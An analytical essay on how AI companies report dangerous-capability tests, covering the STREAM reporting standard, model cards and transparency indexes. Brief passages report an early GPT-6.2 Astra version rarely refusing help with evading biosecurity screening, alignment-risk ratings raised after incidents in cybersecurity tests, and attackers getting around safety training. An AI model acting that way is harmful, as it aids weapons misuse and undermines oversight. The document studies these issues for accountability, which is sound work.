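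The kind of release that lacks a safety report has changed. In the spring and summer of 2025, Google and xAI released their most capable models without one. The known gaps since December 2025 are GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and the Deep Think upgrade, all stronger versions of models that already had a report. Outsiders can miss these gaps more easily, because a search for the model's name turns up a safety report, and they have to read it closely to learn that it covers a weaker version.

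## What do the sections on dangerous capabilities say and leave out?

A safety report can appear on launch day, cover the right model and still leave readers unable to judge its most serious results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has about three pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google concluded that the model was below the framework's critical level because the model's answers were accurate and occasionally usable but not new or detailed enough to help an attacker much. To check this, readers need to know which attackers Google had in mind, what it asked the model and whether the model's safeguards were on during the tests. It would also help to know what result would have changed Google's conclusion.

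### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The group of eight included staff of METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard's first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting the minimum and nothing otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so a typical test has to meet 19 to 23 of them.

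To meet the three criteria on threat relevance, a company first has to name the kind of attacker, the route to harm and the model ability that would help the attacker. These details matter because a test of whether a model can help a novice copy a known pathogen reveals little about whether it can help a state laboratory design a new one. The company also has to print at least one sample question, with sensitive parts blacked out if necessary. Finally, it has to give the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and say whether it chose them before running the test. In one of STREAM's invented examples, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory work. The test is easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, while one that scores higher might have it and needs further testing.

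Nine criteria cover how the company built and graded the test. Multiple-choice questions can be easier than open ones because the options contain clues. OpenAI changed the public benchmark ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open answers when it tested o3. McCaslin and colleagues thought such a change could improve a test, but outsiders can understand it only if the company documents it. For open answers, readers also need to know who the graders were and how often they agreed. If an AI model did the grading, the company should report whether it compared the model's grades with those of human experts, because automated graders tend to favour models from their own family.

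Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. The report should identify the version tested, the active safeguards, the tools the model had and how much time or text it could use. These details can reverse the conclusion. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra software, a longer time limit and the best of five attempts. Only the lower score would clear the model under the 60% threshold from the earlier example.

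The criteria on performance and baselines are mostly ordinary statistics. A company should report the average score, the number of runs and a confidence interval, and often the best score too, since one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. In the imaginary example, the model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run, above the human experts' average of 62%. The report should also describe the experts, because a PhD in microbiology doesn't make someone an expert on every pathogen. A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

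The five criteria for interpretation concern the decision more than the test. To meet them, a company must explain how the evidence supports its conclusion and what finding would prove it wrong. It must also make predictions about future models, describe any notable disagreements and state how much time it had to study the results before deployment. The time matters because testers in this industry work to a launch date.

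STREAM measures only reporting, so a company could earn every point for a badly designed test, or for an excellent test of a dangerous model. The first version does not fully cover red-teaming or uplift studies (experiments that compare people working with and without a model), and companies increasingly base their biology decisions on these. SecureBio also tests models for AI companies, so some of the people who wrote the standard have a professional interest in thorough reporting. That is a reason to read the criteria critically, but most would be familiar to anyone who has reviewed a scientific paper.

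### Scoring two biology sections

Google's section on Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's on Claude Sonnet 4.5 can be compared fairly because both date from autumn 2025 and both companies used LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a test of troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The table uses eight of the 28 criteria. Anthropic's scores are based on an inventory of its section compiled in November 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The inventory records which items are present but not how fully Anthropic covered them, so Anthropic's scores are minimums.

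| STREAM criterion | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | What readers cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and capability | 0.5: low- to medium-resourced attackers, scenarios not described | At least 0.5: separates low-expertise attackers from state-scale programmes | Whether the test is relevant to the danger |
| Scores that rule the ability in or out | 0.5: low scores are an "indirect signal", no figure | At least 0.5: thresholds for both | Whether the model came close to a different verdict |
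| Model version | 0.5: full set of tests on an earlier version | At least 0.5: final tests on the released version | Whether the results apply to the product on sale |
| Safeguards during testing | 0 | At least 0.5: includes versions without the usual refusals | Whether a poor answer shows inability or reluctance |
| Elicitation | 0 | At least 0.5: tools, agent software, extended reasoning | Whether a determined user could get more |
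| Summary statistics | At least 0.5: share of correct answers | At least 0.5: quantitative results | How well the model did |
| Comparison point | At least 0.5: earlier Gemini models | At least 0.5: people and other models | Whether the score is high or low |
| Conclusion tied to evidence | 1 | At least 0.5: ties tests to its safety levels | Why the company decided as it did |

Google's zero for safeguards weakens its conclusion the most. Its experts found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers to open questions "consistently lacked the detail" an attacker would need. The model may have been unable to supply that detail, or its safety training may have made its answers vague. In the second case, an attacker who got around the training might obtain the missing steps. Google's finding therefore supports the claim that Gemini 3 Pro did not help, but not that it could not.

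Without a figure for the threshold, readers also can't work out whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off Google's alert for these weapons under the old rule. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had set off the alert, and Google at first could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench and about the same on the virology test, yet it did not set off the alert. Google DeepMind explained that it had revised its framework to give more weight to real-world harm. This may well be an improvement, but Google published neither the old alert threshold nor the new one.

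Half a point for the model version is generous, because STREAM's minimum includes stating whether the tested version had its full safeguards, and Google did not do so. Google did run limited extra tests on the final version and judged that its capabilities had not changed materially. The best-designed experiment in the section was a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work with either AI models or only the internet. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, so the trial is less direct evidence about the released product. Google called the preliminary results "a useful signal" but gave no figures.

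Google was candid in places. It acknowledged that multiple-choice scores measure knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack, and it reported that the model's answers about nuclear weapons were generally accurate and actionable, though they added little to what is on the web.

Anthropic's section has a gap that these eight criteria do not capture. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company ran no chemical risk evaluations, internal or external, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even a perfect score for the biology section would therefore not measure chemical weapons risk.

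### Company comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in July 2025 and eight in November. The table below summarises its entries on biological and chemical risk and adds later reports.

| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ten or more tests, human and AI baselines (Claude Opus 4) | Tests for two capability levels, thresholds, baselines (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | First biology threshold reached, second not (Claude Opus 5.5, September) |
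| OpenAI | Several tests, human and AI baselines (o3) | More tests, including SecureBio's (GPT-5) | Separate tests for High and Critical levels (GPT-6.2, November) |
| Google | Three public benchmarks, expert questions (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Same model | Safety report of at least 90 pages (Gemini 4 Argon, October) |
| Meta | Mentions tests, gives no results (Llama 4) | Same model, still no details | Not established |
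| xAI | No model card (Grok 3) | Four benchmarks, no risk rating (Grok 4) | Tests under its own framework (Grok 4.20, April) |
| DeepSeek | None (R1) | None (R1) | Not established |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None (GLM-4) | None (GLM-4.6) | Not established |
| Alibaba | Not included | None (Qwen3-Max) | Not established |

xAI changed most between the two tables. For Grok 3, the Future of Life Institute found no model card at all. By November, the card for Grok 4 had benchmark scores for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but no classification under a safety framework, so readers had numbers without a decision. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation "in accordance with" the company's framework. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported tests of whether a model could automate AI research, in July and again in November.

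In July the institute rated the level of detail in sections as "high" or "moderate", based on its own impression. In November it listed their contents instead, which is easier to check. But like other inventories, these tables don't show how extensive each item is, so "human baseline" could mean three experts or thirty.

By autumn 2026, OpenAI had fixed one weakness that STREAM identifies. The contents list of its GPT-6.2 card separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess its High and Critical biology levels from "additional informational assessments", so readers know which results bear on the decision. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test called Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from experiments by seven academics and asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given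 hypothesis. The model was unlikely to have seen the results in training because they were private. OpenAI also disclosed how many results it used, so readers can take into account that the test is small and each result makes up almost 5% of it.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating for cybersecurity after expert-led tests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer outside it. The model also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. A security engineer can see why OpenAI took these results seriously without a pass mark or an average score.

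Anthropic's first biology threshold, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new ones. In 2025 Anthropic could compare test scores with thresholds, but it is hard to measure numerically whether a model can replace a team of rare experts. The biology exercise for Claude Fable 5.2 had no published cutoff score for CB-2. Participants reported operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model. A well-funded attacker with better tools might therefore have got more out of the model than the participants did. Mowshowitz doubted that the method would give advance warning of a model that overcomes its predecessors' weaknesses.

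The automated tests for CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, are also older than the threshold's current definition. In its review of the decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that the newest of these tests, an RNA sequence design task, dated from the Claude Opus 4.8 card of 28 May 2026. Anthropic released several stronger models over the following months and updated the threshold in August. Readers therefore need both the old and new definitions to compare a "not reached" from June with one from September.

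### When one model's tests stand in for another's

Some cards have no dangerous-capability results of their own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) instead cites the fact that a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, had reached no critical level. Google later made the same kind of argument for Gemini 3.5 Flash and, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026), for a live translator. Google built the translator on Gemini 3 Pro but relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, its most capable model at the time.

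The inference is sound only if the stronger model was comfortably below the threshold in a good test and the other model is weaker at the dangerous skill itself, not just on average. The company also must not have given the weaker model special training or tools that matter for that skill. The live translator probably meets these conditions. Google reported only its translation quality, delay and naturalness of speech, so readers can't check the claim that it is less capable, but few people would expect a translator to outperform Google's best reasoning model at designing a pathogen.

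Google gave no separate cybersecurity results for Gemini 3 Flash, which is more concerning. Gemini 3 Pro had already set off the cybersecurity alert, after solving 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older test set and none of 13 in a newer one, so the margin was thin. Google also assesses how far a model could reduce the cost of an attack. Flash lets users trade quality against cost and speed, and a cheaper model could lower the cost of an attack even if it is somewhat less skilled. Google did run extra cybersecurity tests when it released Gemini 3.5 Flash five months later.

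Each substitution also makes the evidence less direct. Google ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, so the assurance for Flash depends on two comparisons between models. The laboratory trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so applying its results to Flash requires a comparison across generations. Under STREAM, the Flash card would earn no credit for results that Google published elsewhere. This rule is harsh on a company that doesn't want to reprint the same pages, but a short table of those results and their limits would satisfy most readers.

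Saying that a model is less capable than another does not show that it is below a risk threshold if the stronger model is above it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both Astra and the smaller Sol as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but rated only Astra as High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI could not have inferred Sol's ratings just from knowing that it was the weaker model.

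The argument also fails for safeguards and behaviour, because these do not improve or decline in step with capability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no clear jump in biological capability over earlier models. But when SecureBio switched off the separate filters for biological content, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had behaved differently under similar conditions. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. If OpenAI had relied on the GPT-6 results, it could have missed the fault.

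The alignment assessments in Anthropic's cards from the summer of 2026 have the same problem. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as less capable than its larger models but still tested it in several risk areas, and judged its alignment risk "very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". A month later, in the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic supported its assessment by comparing the model with Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had also judged very low. By September, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". An assessment that relies on an earlier one can go out of date along with it, and the developer may not go back to correct the card.

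Comparison with an earlier model is more convincing when the company also runs new tests. Anthropic ran its biology evaluations on Claude Opus 5.5, found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and noted that several of the earlier model's disqualifying weaknesses remained. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) similarly lists eight chemical and biological tests for its specialised life-sciences model, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells. This answers Bankston's concern about fine-tuned models, which Fortune reported in 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra in the same format and has its own sections on misuse, jailbreaks and alignment.

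### Outside testers without names

Independent testing could make up for some of these gaps if readers know who did it. Google used "specialist independent groups" to test Gemini 3 Pro but did not name them. For chemical and biological risks, it referred to "the third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell whether there was more than one. The evaluator(s) found that the model might save technically trained users time, while less trained users got "minimal and sometimes negative utility". Testers of radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four levels.

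Google said that these groups chose their own methods and that their results agreed with its own. Without the groups' names, readers can't check the testers' qualifications, ask them whether they accept Google's summary, or find out how long they had and whether they depend on Google for work. The groups tested an earlier version of the model, and readers can't ask them whether the difference mattered.

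Some anonymity is reasonable, because people who know how to build a biological or nuclear weapon may not want their names in a public document. Under STREAM, a company can withhold details that would identify individual graders, but must give their qualifications and any institutional affiliation. Google could have named organisations on the same principle, as it did with Panoplia Laboratories.

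SecureBio's report shows that a named tester can add detail about how a model was tested. SecureBio gained access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and received updated versions on 6 November. It had a week with those versions before delivering its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The report shows which safeguards were on or off, and that OpenAI fixed a problem the testers found. OpenAI also names the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, in the contents list of its GPT-6 Astra card.

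### Page counts

Companies and their critics sometimes treat a model card's length as a measure of openness. Comparisons from July 2026 list Claude Fable 5's card at 319 pages, GPT-5.6's at 77 and Gemini 3's at 26. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an unofficial archive entry, reports that the Fable figure matches the PDF. The other two figures are unconfirmed, and Gemini's depends on what the counter included. Google DeepMind only summarises evaluation results in its model cards and publishes them in full in separate safety reports, so counting one document understates what it published.

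The Future of Life Institute's table from July 2025 allows a better comparison, because it also counts the pages about severe risks.

| Model | Total pages | Pages on severe risks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 122 | 36 | 30% |
| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 51% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| Llama 4 | 14.5 | 1 | 7% |

DeepSeek's document was longer than Google's but contained nothing about safety evaluations. Meta's was almost as long as Google's and had one page on severe risks, which gave no results. OpenAI's card was about a quarter the length of Anthropic's but devoted a larger share of its length to severe risks.

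Dangerous capabilities can be hard to find in long cards that cover many subjects. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the section on severe risks starts on page 71, after sections on health advice, hallucinations and alignment. OpenAI moved it forward in the GPT-6.2 card, where Turner found the biology results on pages 7 to 22. Cards also repeat material from one model to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) skipped much of the GPT-6.2 card because the material was what anyone would expect, but accepted that OpenAI had to include it in case something went wrong.

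The information Google left out of its Gemini 3 Pro section would not take many pages. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. One sentence could state which safeguards were on, and a two-row table could give the threshold. Extra length helps when it adds sample questions, results under different conditions or a full account of the grading, but a page count doesn't show whether the extra text is this kind of detail or repetition.

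### The case for withholding detail

Companies have a serious argument for leaving some things out. A full account of a biology test could contain instructions for obtaining a pathogen or completing a difficult step in an attack. Even without instructions, it could draw attention to a promising method or show attackers where a model is most useful. Details of elicitation pose a similar risk, because describing how testers defeated the safeguards also shows others how to defeat them. In cybersecurity, publishing unrepaired vulnerabilities that GPT-6 Astra had found would have put people at risk.

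McCaslin and colleagues accept this argument and designed STREAM around it. A company can black out the pathogen and the procedure in a sample question while leaving enough for readers to see how hard the question is. If it has to omit something entirely, it can avoid losing points by giving the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing that body's statement about them. The reporting on GPT-6 Astra similarly described what the model achieved but not how to repeat it, though it followed no formal procedure.

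Security also justifies fewer omissions than companies might like. Most of STREAM's criteria concern facts that would be useless to an attacker, such as the number of questions, the graders' qualifications and the width of a confidence interval. Of the information missing from Google's section, only a detailed account of elicitation could plausibly help someone misuse the model. Publishing a threshold could show attackers which models are close to it, but Google already gives away much the same information when it announces that a model has set off an alert.

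Outside statements also have a weakness, since readers must trust a body that has seen evidence they haven't. That trust is hard to justify if the company doesn't name the body or if the body had only a few days to work. SecureBio delivered its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after gaining access to the model. That was enough time to find a fault in the model's refusals, but SecureBio would have needed much longer to confirm that the company had drawn out everything the model could do.

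## Do the transparency indexes show disclosure shrinking?

Comparing two biology sections takes close reading, and the result applies only to those two models. Researchers who want to follow many companies over several years use indexes, which score each company's disclosures. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led group has published since 2023. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, takes its title from this drop. About two-thirds of the drop comes from a change in which companies the group scored. The rest is harder to interpret because the questions changed too.

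### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies can adapt for many products, so the term covers frontier models and much smaller ones. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, labour and computing power. Model indicators cover its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and downstream indicators cover its users, its effects and the company's rules for using it. For example, a company gets one point for disclosing how much computing power the final training run used, and another for naming the outsiders who tested the model before release. The researchers score each company on one flagship model, which for OpenAI in 2025 was o3. A company scores zero on an indicator if it publishes too little to earn the point, even if it did the work.

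For the first edition, in October 2023, the group scored ten companies from public sources, and the average was 37. Since then it has asked companies to submit reports that address every indicator. Two researchers score each answer independently, and the company can then contest the scores and supply more information. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported an average of 58 for 14 companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average of 40.69 for 13 companies. Seven of them submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources, with help from an AI agent that found some documents they had missed.

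There appears to be no 2026 edition yet, although one could still follow, since the last came out on 9 December 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the 2025 paper. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate annual survey of the field, repeats the 2025 finding. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a paper from November, still gives the drop from 2024 to 2025 as the latest result.

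The table below shows the nine companies that the group scored in both 2024 and 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
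| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of the nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

Six of these companies have been in every edition. Their average score rose from 36 in 2023 to 54 in 2024, then fell to 43 in 2025, so on this measure they were still more open than in 2023. Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores of the six in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

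### Testing the fall from 58 to 40

The average score fell by 17.2 points from 2024 to 2025, but the two averages cover different groups of companies. Five developers that averaged 62.6 in 2024 were missing in 2025, which accounts for 2.6 points of the fall. The addition of four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5, accounts for another 8.5. The remaining 6.1 points come from a lower average among the nine companies scored in both years.

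Some companies' departures from the index are themselves a loss of disclosure. Microsoft and Stability AI both submitted reports in 2024, but in 2025 Microsoft declined and Stability AI did not reply to the request. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The group contacted more companies in 2025 (23, up from 19), but the number of reports halved, from 14 to 7. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

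Participation also raises scores, because a company that writes its own report can disclose information that no search would find. In 2024, companies used the reporting process to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without these disclosures, the 2024 average would have been about 44. The index's own process therefore produced much of the peak from which scores later fell, although the information did become public.

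In 2025, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. The difference in method explains only part of this gap. Six indicators depend on something that is public by nature, such as a change log or downloadable model weights, so a search should find whatever exists. On these, the companies that wrote reports still averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the others. Companies that decline to take part seem to be less open in general.

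Anthropic and Mistral are the only two of the nine matched companies that wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The average for the other seven fell only from 56.0 to 54.1. But the change in who wrote the reports cannot explain all of Mistral's drop. Mistral also switched its flagship from a model whose weights anyone could download in 2024 to a closed model in 2025, which earned the company no upstream points.

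The indicators changed even more than the companies did. Of the 100 in the 2025 edition, 55 are new, 36 are revised and nine are unchanged. Many are stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by vaguely describing what its model can do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. A few are more lenient. The researchers now ask only about the five largest sources of training data, and they often give credit to a company that lacks information but names the supplier that has it. Wan and colleagues did not rescore the 2024 reports with the new indicators, so nobody can calculate how much of the 6.1 points comes from the changed indicators.

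Some of the decline in disclosure is real regardless of which questions the indexes use. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy it used in training. Meta still disclosed the type of chip it had trained on but no longer the number, and it published no technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how the company finds and bans people who misuse its models, while the card for o3 has very little on the subject.

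The average for the nine also hides what happened at the frontier. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI fell from 51.8 to 38.3 on average, a drop of 13.5 points, and large gains at IBM and Writer offset it. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the history of the index, but IBM earned it with a family of small models. The company estimated the total cost of one of them at $10 million. It sells to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers want to know what is in a model because they take on some of its risks. (Stanford has partnerships with both IBM and Google, which the researchers disclose and say did not affect the scores.)

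*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoids the problem of changing questions by applying the same 24 of the 2025 indicators, all about a model's initial training, to 41 entries from 17 model families. In ten of those families, it compares each release with the one before it. Scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Developers gained 28 points in total and lost 38, an average net loss of less than half a point out of 24 per release. DeepSeek's score fell from six to three over several releases.

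This supports the view that disclosure about training data and computing power is slowly declining. But the study covers only models with downloadable weights, so it leaves out GPT, Claude and Gemini. Islam and Zaman also used a language model for the initial scoring, though both then checked every score.

The industry-wide decline between 2024 and 2025 is probably real but much smaller than 17 points. About 11 of those points reflect a change in the sample, and the published data are not enough to tell how much of the other six reflects less disclosure and how much reflects changes in measurement. The evidence of a decline is strongest for Meta and OpenAI, because both wrote their own reports in both years and dropped information they had previously given.

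### Safety testing, training data and use after release

Only ten of the 100 indicators cover the model's risks and its built-in safeguards, the two subjects closest to safety testing. A company's total score could therefore fall steeply while its safety reports stayed as good as before, or rise while they got worse.

The share of available points that companies earned fell in all three areas of the index, from 46% to 27% for upstream indicators, from 61% to 46% for model indicators and from 65% to 49% for downstream indicators. These figures also reflect changes in the companies scored and the questions asked, so the differences between areas are more informative than the size of each fall.

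Companies earned 51% of the points for disclosure about computing power in 2024 and 26% in 2025. The score for capabilities fell further, from 89% to 40%, but this is one of the subjects where the researchers tightened the questions most. Scores rose from 31% to 37% for safeguards built into the model and from 57% to 69% for acceptable use policies. The score for rules on how the model should behave barely changed, going from 69% to 67%. Disclosure about training data was poor in both years. Companies earned 34% of the points for data in 2024, and in 2025 they earned 31% for where the data came from and 15% for what it contained. The average score for risks was 32% in 2025, but it can't be compared directly with 2024 because the researchers merged three older subjects into one.

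For frontier developers, the contrast between safety testing and everything else is sharper.

| Subject, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| Sources of training data | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 31% |
| Contents of training data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 15% |
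| Computing power | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 11% | 26% |
| Usage data | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Users and impact | 29% | 14% | 29% | 14% | 0% | 29% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclose far more about risks and safeguards than the average company, probably because they publish system cards, but neither earned any points for disclosures about computing power. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Google would not have earned a point for this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it published the model's card three weeks late. OpenAI's low total of 35 therefore comes mostly from secrecy about data, computing power and customers. That secrecy matters to copyright holders and to anyone studying AI's energy use, but the total is a poor measure of whether OpenAI's safety reports are complete.

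Disclosure about risks also has gaps. Only IBM published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its risk evaluations. Five companies named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks, and Google, Meta and xAI were not among them. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot rule out that a model was trained on the questions. The indicators are also less detailed than STREAM's 28 criteria, so a company can earn the point for risk evaluation with a section that would score badly on STREAM.

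Companies across the industry disclose little about how people use their models after release. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic did better than other frontier developers because it published analyses of a million conversations and of the kinds of work people do with Claude.

Companies can rank very differently when an index scores different topics. *AI Transparency Atlas* gives 45% of its total score to safety evaluations and critical risks, and xAI and Anthropic both reach about 80% on it, whereas xAI's 14 on the Stanford index was the joint lowest score. Timing explains some of the difference, since the Stanford group scored Grok 3, which had no model card, and the Atlas also draws on documents for later models. The Atlas also uses a much cheaper method, in which three language models vote on whether a topic is absent, mentioned or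 covered in detail, at a cost of less than $3 for 50 models. The Atlas score is better evidence that xAI now publishes something on most topics than that its reports are good.

### Scores for the White House pledges

In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scores the 16 companies that had signed the pledges. Apple had joined the original 15 in July 2024. They used the wording of the eight pledges to define 30 yes-or-no indicators, and accepted only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest. Vague wording, such as "advanced privacy", caused much of the disagreement.

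The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies averaged a higher score, 64%, on the pledge to publish reports, but they earned most of those points on the easier parts. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps market them, and all but Apple listed prohibited uses. Only five got credit for reporting safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. IBM and Nvidia each scored 86% on publication without that point. Anthropic was the only company to earn all seven points. OpenAI did not earn the two points for describing its model's limitations and the uses it was suited to.

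The overall average of 53% is a rough figure. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no such models. Some scores for security and testing are probably too low, because a company may have kept its pledge without publishing proof. The publication scores are more reliable, since the companies promised to publish. IBM and Nvidia would also struggle to argue that their models were too weak to need a report. Wang and colleagues point out that the September 2023 text, which both signed, covers any model more powerful than the company's own best so far.

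The study covers a single point in time, so it cannot show a trend, but it helps explain the Stanford results. OpenAI scored 83% on the pledges, which are mostly about safety and security, but 35 on the Stanford index, which allots a third of its points to data, computing power and other inputs. IBM scored 53% on the pledges and 95 on the index. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 signatories had earned no points for publishing how they protect their model weights from theft. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies they assessed disclosed such measures, partly because the index had prompted them to. The two lists of companies differ, but disclosure on this security topic seems to have improved while the average index score fell.

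Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also scored 11 points higher on the Stanford index than those that did not. The code came out midway through the scoring, so the signatories were probably already more open.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The most recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026, which grades companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic ranked first of the nine companies, with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

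Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, using 37 indicators in six categories. They relied largely on the companies' public policies, research and disclosures, and on a survey from the institute that let each company add to that record. Five of the nine companies completed the survey. The four that did not respond, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, included all three companies with failing grades. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said that companies had shown little or no interest in the survey at first, so participation has risen, while participation in the Stanford index has fallen. Anthropic, for example, answered this survey but did not write its own report for Stanford in 2025.

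The grades measure both conduct and disclosure, and the overall grade does not separate the two. The reviewers' main complaint was about conduct. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if a model approached a danger threshold. A company could get a worse grade for this even if it published as much as before.

The institute's reviewers include prominent researchers who share its concerns about catastrophic risks from AI, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. A panel with different views might have graded more generously, especially on existential safety, the industry's weakest category. The reviewers' views are less likely to have affected the order of the companies, which broadly agrees with other evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI also had the top scores in the study of the White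 House pledges, and xAI tied with Midjourney for the lowest score in Stanford's index.

Mistral objected that the institute's approach penalises open models like its own. When a company releases a model's weights, its customers decide how to adapt the model and which safety controls to add, so a reviewer looking for the developer's own controls will find fewer. Mistral also argued that outsiders can examine an open model for themselves, which is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

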